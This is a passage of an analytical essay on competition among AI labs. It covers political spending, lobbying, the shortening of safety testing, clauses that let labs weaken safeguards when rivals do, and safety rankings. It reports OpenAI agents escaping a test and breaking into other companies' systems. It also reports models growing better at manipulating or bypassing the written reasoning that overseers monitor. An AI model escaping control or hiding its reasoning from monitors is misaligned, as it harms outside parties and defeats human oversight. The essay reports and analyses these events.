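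Fear of a rival's power can drive a race as strongly as a desire for power. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a founder who expects a rival's victory to end in dictatorship has an enmity close to 1, even without wanting to rule. Such a founder should welcome a deal that guaranteed nobody would get that power, but a would-be dictator would not. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He evidently saw no conflict between restraint and rapid expansion, since the same email proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

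Dario Amodei seems to have had a similar fear about OpenAI, where he used to work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by The Information, reports that he has long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. That account relies largely on investors and current and former employees. In public, Amodei has said he is uncomfortable with private companies building AI at all, and he suggests joint governance rather than control by the government alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026).

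### The allegation about Amodei

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker made a much more direct allegation on the *All-In* podcast. He said "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic might at some point be "the only private company in the world". Baker didn't claim to have heard the remark himself, and he didn't name his sources.

Anthropic's chief communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. After Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic employee, called it "completely false", Baker thanked him for "setting the record straight". But Baker added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*.

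Amodei answered Baker in a long post on X, writing that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", because models improve as developers put more computing power into them. According to Kahn, Amodei distinguished this from the claim that only one or a few companies would exist. Sacks pointed out that Amodei never directly addressed the remark.

Even an accurate quotation would be weak evidence of a plan, since the speaker could have been boasting, joking or giving a warning. The story shouldn't count as evidence of what Anthropic wants, because it has no named witness and Baker has accepted the correction.

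### Who paid for what in the 2026 elections

Election spending by the companies and their executives is much better documented. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Two opposing networks did most of the spending (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

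The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. In April the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In the second quarter it gave $10 million each to two of its affiliates, Think Big and American Mission (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

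Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and Amodei gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic has given a nonprofit in the network millions of dollars on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. The condition may make little difference, because the group can use Anthropic's money for other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

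News reports often describe this as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. Despite its headline, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) listed the main donors as Brockman, the investor Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman's donation doesn't commit OpenAI to a policy, just as Amodei's signature on a letter doesn't commit Anthropic. Anthropic's gift is different because the company itself made it. Another company, Meta, had spent $1.9 million by late June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker.

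AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The table lists some of these races. Its figures come from Stan, White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and, for the Texas race, The Texas Tribune (2026).

| Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
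| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Won the primary, lost the general election |
| Texas House race, Republican primary | Leading the Future | About $372,000 for Chris Gober | Gober won the nomination |
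| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Won the primary, lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won the seat |

The New York primary was by far the most expensive, with estimates of the total ranging from Sledge's $21.3 million to Mukunda's $29 million. Leading the Future set out to beat Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and had co-sponsored the state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Fortune (2026) reported that on election night he told the two companies he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". The two sides' spending of more than $20 million largely cancelled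 out, and Lasher owed neither side anything.

Both networks had impressive records in the primaries. By one count in CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. But White points out that crypto groups, whose methods the AI groups copied, spent on near-certain winners partly to improve their success rate. Sledge's analysis found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

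The AI groups did badly in those contested races. White counted nine competitive races that candidates backed by AI or crypto money had lost by the morning after the election. AI groups had supported six of those candidates, and in four of the six races the AI money came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside the two main networks. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress that night, so some of these Republicans might have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Even before the vote, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

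Mukunda argues that the industry's spending can influence politicians even when it fails to defeat its target, because they now know that the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes. That is plausible, but politicians will fear the spending only if it sometimes succeeds. White makes this point about crypto groups, which spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate and failed. The AI industry's political network can't reliably defeat a state legislator, so it is far from controlling a government.

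### What the companies lobby for

Companies also try to change bills directly, and the labs have again taken different sides. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major lab to support SB 53, California's law requiring more transparency from frontier developers, and that it repeatedly opposed a federal plan to block state AI laws for a decade. Amodei says that early this year most of the industry was still pushing to override all state regulation.

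Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. He sees this as part of a long history of technology companies "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That reply, as it appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, doesn't address the audits. Bores isn't neutral, since a network funded partly by OpenAI's president had just spent millions to defeat him. But his charge is specific enough to check against the record in each state.

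People who favour lighter regulation use rivalry with China to make their case. American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas praised his support for investing in technology to "defeat China" and never mentioned AI. Sacks argues that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China wouldn't adopt the same constraints, though Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content. Musk also cited China inside OpenAI in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about the country's AI plans to his co-founders and suggested that it was another reason for OpenAI to "change course". They were moving towards a for-profit company at the time.

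Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that labs describe AI as a contest between nations because this is the most effective way to get money and favourable rules from both American parties. She points to an article in which Altman called for huge public investment in AI infrastructure and repeatedly used "us" to mean both himself and the United States. Her explanation holds even if the labs are sincere, and she herself thinks AI is too powerful to let rivals lead. Whether or not competition with China makes racing necessary, people who tell voters that the country must win will find it harder to ask them later for a slowdown.

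### Do the labs' safety proposals protect the labs?

According to the capture critique, a costly rule may protect the big company it restrains, because that company can afford tests and paperwork that would ruin a small one. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser, makes this argument about three of Amodei's proposals: government power to block models that fail independent safety tests, mandatory compliance rules, and controls on chip exports. He argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that restricting open-source models would push their users towards paid services such as Anthropic's. He compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics.

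Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He noted that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and that the federal tests Anthropic supports would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. His preferred form of pacing would hold back the very best models without limiting those catching up. He wrote that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs."

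That answer works well for a ten-person start-up but less well for the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic, because a challenger loses its exemption as it nears the frontier, just when it begins to threaten the leader. A safety rule probably should start there, since that is where the most dangerous models are, but it can still help the company in front. Amodei has also promised that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice commercial advantage. It is hard to see how a leader could let its rivals catch up without sacrificing some, so a draft law would have to settle whether he means to let them catch up or to preserve the leader's advantage.

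Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the critique from the opposite side, as a supporter of strong regulation. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but describes his plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", open to revision whenever they get in the company's way. He is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. He expects evaluators paid a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn to end up applying for jobs there, and if they are paid as much as the staff, he thinks the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it.

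This is a more serious problem than the cost of paperwork, because a lab could capture its evaluators before any regulator existed. It also applies to the standards body that Hassabis has proposed and Amodei supports, which would be modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body. But Karpf's argument is a reason to make evaluators answer to a government rather than to do without them. Kahn makes a similar point about the cost of rules. Big restaurant chains cope with food safety laws more easily than small restaurants, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the laws.

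The labs have had little to capture so far, because the federal government has no dedicated AI regulator, though Congress is considering bills to create one. Anthropic also hasn't got its way on the details. Amodei wanted open-weight models to be tested as they approached the frontier, but Benzinga reported in August that the White House had told companies it would exempt those models. Leading the Future's preference for light regulation is closer to the administration's position, but that doesn't show capture, since officials may oppose regulation for their own reasons.

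### Would a government let a company win?

A lab that wanted power over the state would face governments with armies, courts and enormous budgets, which can ban its product, refuse to buy it or seize the company. Even a well-meaning lab would face this obstacle if it won the race to build the most powerful AI. To keep the world safe, it would have to stop every careless rival, in any country, from building one too. That would require authority over governments, and they would have little reason to grant it.

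In 2017 Brockman seems to have assumed that the government would eventually take charge. He sketched OpenAI's path as a nonprofit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date.

Mukunda offers the British East India Company as a warning. It had an army of about 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's, and it collected taxes and ran courts in India. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned its stock or took its pay. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian rebellion of 1857, but by then the company had ruled much of India for a century. So a state with the power to end a company's rule can still leave it in place for generations, especially if legislators profit from it and the people it harms live elsewhere. AI companies have no such army, and they depend on data centers that a government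 could reach.

The US government used several of these powers against Anthropic in 2026. The company's dispute with the Pentagon led to a federal ban on its technology and a national security label, but it kept growing. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, according to Kahn. Refusing to buy therefore gives the government limited control over a company with so many other customers.

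Control over access to models gives the government stronger leverage. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Companies may also be able to use such restrictions against each other. The Information reported in *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* that the head of Amazon, which owns shares in Anthropic, had raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models before the government acted. Yet by late September Amodei had attended a private dinner with President Trump at the White House, according to *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026). Officials were evidently willing to bargain with Anthropic as well as punish it.

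The events of 2026 support the view that the American government can overrule a leading lab today, but they don't show that other governments can. Britain's government could do little about the June restriction, and afterward it began to study how much the country would suffer if it lost access to American models.

The events of 2026 also did not show what would happen if a company had AI strong enough to defeat a state's security forces, or if the state sided with the winning company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A government that believes this might protect the leading lab instead of restraining it, and the two could then hold power together.

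A lab can prefer a deal without being certain that the government would stop it from keeping political power. In the earlier example of a prize that was part profit and part political power, a joint race was worth 37.5 to each lab if the winner kept the power and 18.5 if the government prevented that, while a deal was worth 27.7. If each lab thinks the government has a 52% chance of preventing it, the race's expected value falls by 52% of the 19-point difference, to about 27.6, slightly less than the deal.

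### Lobbying for a deal or against one

There is strong evidence that AI companies and their executives lobby for favourable rules. The evidence also supports the suspicion that some safety proposals would help the labs that propose them, but not the claim that those labs have already captured a regulator. The claim that a winning company could replace a government remains a prediction about future technology. The evidence that anyone wants to replace a government consists of inference, old fears about rivals and one disputed piece of hearsay.

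Lobbying doesn't show that a company would refuse a slowdown, because a lab that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals would have good reason to lobby for a law that bound all of them. Anthropic's support for state laws and its gift to Public First fit that description, although Karpf is right that the company mostly asks for practices it has already adopted. Anthropic would be more convincing if it backed a specific rule that would make it lose its lead.

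The aims of Leading the Future are harder to reconcile with wanting a deal. National rules could in principle bind every American lab better than any single state's rules can, but overriding state laws before Congress replaces them would remove existing binding rules. Much of the network's money comes from investors, so its aims are a poor guide to what OpenAI as a company would accept.

OpenAI's lobbying on audits would be better evidence. A coordinated slowdown needs outsiders who can check what each lab is doing, so a company that fights mandatory audits makes a deal harder to reach, even if it only wants to avoid the expense. It could reasonably object to facing a different audit in every state, but then it should be willing to support a national one.

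## Has competition lowered safety standards?

Labs can cut back on safety work for reasons unrelated to their rivals, such as finding a faster way to run a test, deciding that a precaution was useless, or being badly organised. To blame competition, we need to know that a standard fell, that a rival's move came first, and that other causes are less likely. A case that meets all three conditions is strong evidence of a race to the bottom. A case that meets only the first two is moderate evidence, and one that shows only a lower standard is weak evidence.

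The same test can identify a race to the top. A standard must rise after pressure from rivals, staff or customers, and there must be no law or accident that explains the change better.

### Testing times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to check new models for dangers from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Eight people familiar with the matter also told the newspaper that testing had fewer resources and was less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, said publicly that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would reveal stronger abilities, according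 to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

OpenAI shortened its safety testing after a rival's release. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best, and Altman responded that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Shorter testing is an obvious way to do that, but the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI shortened its tests because of DeepSeek.

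OpenAI gave another explanation four days after the newspaper's report, in a new version of its policy on testing for severe dangers. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI can now improve models with less training, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that can keep up, with slower studies by experts as a check. GPT-4 was also a bigger step than most later updates, which might justify testing it for longer. But automated tests are better at finding dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they don't fully replace the lost months. The case is moderate evidence that competition lowered a standard.

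Testing times haven't kept falling since then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, found that outside testers apparently had the longest documented access of any recent model with GPT-5, which was released four months after the newspaper's report. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies, OpenAI and Google each reported that the outside tester with the longest continuous access had between two and three weeks, for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respectively. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of serious risks.

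These numbers don't form a trend, because they measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 is a whole testing period, the "days" in 2025 are how long some testers had, and the 2026 figures are for whichever outsider had the longest access. Google described outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 as lasting "a number of weeks", which could be more or less than it allows now. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

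Testers also need access and independence, not just time. In June 2026, METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with far more access than ordinary customers get, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

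Outside evaluators with good access to a model may still be unable to test what matters most. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received unreleased details of GPT-5.5's safeguards but couldn't properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff were using the model widely. Testing that late can't prevent an accident inside the lab, though it can still protect customers.

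Labs have also become less willing to run human uplift trials, which are among the slowest tests. In these trials, researchers measure whether people with an AI model do better than people without it at a dangerous task, such as a step in making a biological weapon. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. An outside laboratory ran one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's documents for Gemini 3.1 Pro mention none. None of the nine companies reported a trial for the flagship model that the institute assessed. A lab that releases a model every few weeks has an obvious reason to skip a study that takes months, but it may also reasonably decide that a slightly better model doesn't need a new one. Nobody has linked these omissions to a rival's move, so they are weak evidence that competition has lowered safety standards.

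### Safety documentation

When labs release a model, they usually publish a model card or system card that describes its abilities, its dangers and the tests they ran. In 2025 several labs released models without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI (now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

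All this happened while the labs were releasing models in quick succession, so competition is a plausible cause. But Google had labelled its release experimental, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's strongest model. xAI had no settled practice to abandon, so it is hard to argue that its standard fell. These cases are weak evidence that competition lowered standards, although a lab that can avoid a duty by calling a model experimental can release it sooner.

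Incomplete safety documents are now a bigger problem than missing ones. OpenAI published a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that covers the model's resistance to misuse and its alignment, meaning how reliably it tries to do what people would consider right. But Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the summary of its model card. The institute's reviewers also found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessments, which included no data on whether its model could do AI research.

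The law has also changed labs' incentives. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. A lab under competitive pressure can still publish a policy with little detail, but publishing nothing now carries a legal risk.

### Clauses about rivals

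OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its own requirements for that type of danger, but only if it

- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
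- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the condition had drawn criticism.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop 50%. The third condition would allow OpenAI to go down to 51%. The first condition is supposed to prevent such a drop, but attackers who can already use the rival's model gain little from a second one. OpenAI could therefore argue that the overall risk has barely changed, and that argument would be easier to make if the rival's safeguards were even weaker.

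The argument is sometimes sound. If a model that anyone can download already explains how to make a particular weapon, a second lab that refuses to explain it annoys honest users and protects almost nobody. The argument is much weaker when each careless system adds its own danger. If one lab's AI agents might escape and attack other companies' computers, a second lab with equally loose controls roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

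Other labs have similar terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause on its own with a weaker one that depends partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's current policy also separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are stricter. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, while Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or extending particular protections. Google and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause. One of the institute's reviewers thought that all the developers had given themselves room to be less strict when competitors are.

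A clause like OpenAI's allows a lab to lower a standard, but it doesn't show that the lab has done so. Anthropic's change is better evidence, because Anthropic did weaken a promise and its new terms mention competitors. That makes the cause unusually clear, though no particular move by a rival seems to have triggered the change. Anthropic might also have decided that its old promise was a mistake regardless of what its rivals did, so this is stronger evidence than the cuts to OpenAI's testing but not conclusive.

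### How the labs compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas.

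| Company | Score | Grade since winter 2025 | Publishes its own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Same | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Down | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Same | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Up | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Down | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Same | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Down | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Down | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | New to the index | No |

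Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade went down and one went up. This may not show a general decline, because the institute had also changed the test. It added two indicators, for serious incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing. The panel also gained a new member.

The index partly measures openness rather than safety. The institute can't check most of what companies tell it, and only five of the nine answered its survey. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe. These two indicators can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, but they do raise the scores of companies that agree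 with the institute.

The three leading American labs have the three highest scores, whereas we might expect careless labs to lead if cutting safety work were an easy way to get ahead. Money probably explains much of this, because a rich lab can pay for both more computing power and a larger safety team. Z.ai told the institute that its safety team had just over ten technical staff. The ranking shows that a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still be ahead of them, but it doesn't show how careful the leaders would be without competition.

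Even the leaders scored no higher than a D+ in the area that deals with threats to human survival. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing such risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". A lab can win a race to the top by being slightly better than its competitors, even if none of them is close to being safe enough.

### What insiders saw

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years doing research at the two companies and said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). His announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight.

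Coxon made a more limited claim to a reporter the next day. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but worried that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

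Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have missed decisions made before he arrived or by other teams. But he is one of the few people who have seen both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. He also gave up money to speak, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly. His testimony is good evidence that people inside the labs feel pressure to race. It is also evidence that this pressure had not yet lowered a standard in the part of Anthropic he saw.

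Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", Axios reported. Hubinger is better placed than Coxon was to know what the company does about safety, but also has more reason to defend it.

OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own warning two days before Coxon resigned. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He can see almost everything OpenAI does, but he has to judge other labs from what they publish and what people tell him.

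He was most revealing about competition when he explained why OpenAI works towards AI that can improve itself. He wrote that the company believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but stressed that he wasn't saying researchers as a group should speed up. Senior people rarely say so directly that a company is doing something because of the race, and he might not choose the same course for the field as a whole. His explanation concerns what OpenAI builds, though, and doesn't show that the company tests it less carefully.

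Pachocki also described a safety method that is getting weaker for mostly technical reasons. OpenAI monitors its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, because doing so might teach a model to hide its intentions. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their written reasoning and at solving problems without it. Competition didn't cause these problems, though it may give OpenAI a reason to keep going despite them.

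Competition even helped to protect the method at first. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the written reasoning from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid having to supervise that reasoning, but hiding it also made it harder for other labs to train their own models on it. When safety and commercial advantage favour the same decision, that decision is weak evidence of which the lab would choose if they conflicted.

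### When labs held something back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but did not release it to the general public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks on them without human help. Some of its runs cost less than $50. Anthropic waited until June to offer the public Fable 5, a successor with safeguards.

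For about two months, Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid for its strongest model. A lab that always put speed first would have sold it to everyone. But Anthropic also had selfish reasons to hold back. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, the company could have faced lawsuits and a furious government. The US government suspended even Fable 5 within days of its release. Restricting Mythos also did a lot for Anthropic's reputation while the company was preparing to sell shares. Whatever Anthropic's motives, competition was not strong enough to force it to put the model on the market.

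The Mythos case is less convincing as the start of a race to the top. Later restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model were similar but came from the government, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI felt pressure to match Anthropic. This doesn't rule out that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic.

OpenAI's best example came after its agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems in July. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. A later Axios story described a pause in parts of its frontier development. Huamani reported more narrowly that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. The extent of the pause is uncertain, but OpenAI evidently stopped some of its work without waiting for rivals to do the same.

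OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the breach. A lab can probably pause this briefly without giving its rivals much of an advantage. OpenAI also had to fix the fault, since another breach would have been embarrassing and expensive. The accident explains the pause better than any pressure to be the most careful lab, and a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety required a year.

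A lab could also limit what a model can do. Suppose a lab lets anyone download its models, and it removes cyberattack material from the training data, which lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. Users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards against dangerous requests, but it is harder to add knowledge the model never learned. The choice of training material therefore matters more for such a model than for one that stays on a company's own computers.

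If the lab's previous model had scored 30%, the new one would still gain 50 percentage points instead of 60. It would be much better at hacking than its predecessor, and so probably more dangerous. A lab under heavy competitive pressure might accept that 10-point loss, especially if customers didn't much miss what the lab had removed.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei's account of the race to the top relies on recruits who choose the more careful lab and tell its competitors why. An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose an outside audit would cost each of two labs $20 million a year. If only one lab has an audit, it attracts recruits who are worth $30 million to it, and the other lab loses $30 million. If its rival has no audit, a lab gains $10 million by paying for one. If its rival has one, the lab loses $20 million by paying for its own audit, but $30 million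 by going without. Both labs therefore pay, because each is better off paying whatever the other does.

Neither lab ends up with an advantage in hiring, and both are $20 million worse off than if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the labs, but in this case the public benefits because they can't agree to hold back. Neither can drop its audit alone without losing recruits. But if they dropped their audits together, both would save money and the recruits would have nowhere better to go, so competition protects the standard only while at least one lab is willing to have an audit when the other doesn't.

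For hiring to improve a safety practice, recruits must also be able to see it. An engineer choosing between two job offers can compare published safety policies, but usually can't find out how many days each lab gave its testers. Hiring could therefore improve the policies while testing gets worse. Coxon's resignation suggests that employees who have seen the hidden practices can help by leaving and describing them, but this works only if they are willing to lose money and friends, and if enough people listen.

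Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Customers have reason to demand protection from harm to themselves, such as an AI agent deleting their files or leaking their secrets, but less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers from a pandemic. Some customers, such as the Pentagon, also want fewer restrictions. If Anthropic had done what the Pentagon wanted in their dispute, it would have lowered a standard.

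The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its grades partly to create reputational pressure against incentives to put profit before safety. Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The institute hoped for this kind of change, but Meta also had to prepare for new laws.

Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. Outsiders cannot easily check how often a rival changed its policy because a candidate turned down its job offer, or whether the change was worthwhile. The spread of published safety frameworks is easier to check.

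### Do weaker terms spread too?

Anthropic published the first of the major labs' safety frameworks in September 2023. It set out the dangerous abilities the company would look for and the protections each would require. OpenAI released its version that December, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025.

Labs read and copy each other's safety policies, as the race to the top requires. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its two main kinds of internal report, on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. It also credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track.

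Governments are part of the reason other companies adopted frameworks. Meta and xAI were among the companies that promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and both published theirs only afterwards. Mistral made the same promise but still has no framework, and neither do the three Chinese companies in the institute's index. OpenAI and Google adopted frameworks early, after Anthropic but before any binding law, which is moderate evidence of a race to the top. We can't tell from this whether they feared losing recruits, wanted to please governments or thought Anthropic had had a good idea.

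The same three labs also adopted clauses about rivals. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. OpenAI added its clause two months later. The labs may have reached the idea separately, since OpenAI doesn't credit anyone for its clause, but elsewhere OpenAI cites a version of Anthropic's policy that contained one.

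Borrowing can narrow a policy in less obvious ways. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the power of AI to change people's beliefs, as a danger under its framework. It said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, which it had based partly on those of Meta, a less cautious competitor. OpenAI might have dropped the category without Meta's example, and it still has rules against political manipulation.

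Military work shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all dropped their bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. A lab that kept its ban while the others took defence contracts would have lost money and influence, so competition is a plausible cause. But governments were also offering more of this work, and some executives believe democracies need AI for their defence. Anthropic also refused to remove its last two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which shows that a lab doesn't have to match its rivals on everything.

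When several labs weaken their safety promises at about the same time, competition for recruits no longer discourages them from doing so. A recruit who dislikes the conditions Anthropic has attached to its promises can't punish the company by joining OpenAI, Google or Meta, because all three have weakened their promises as well.

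## Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

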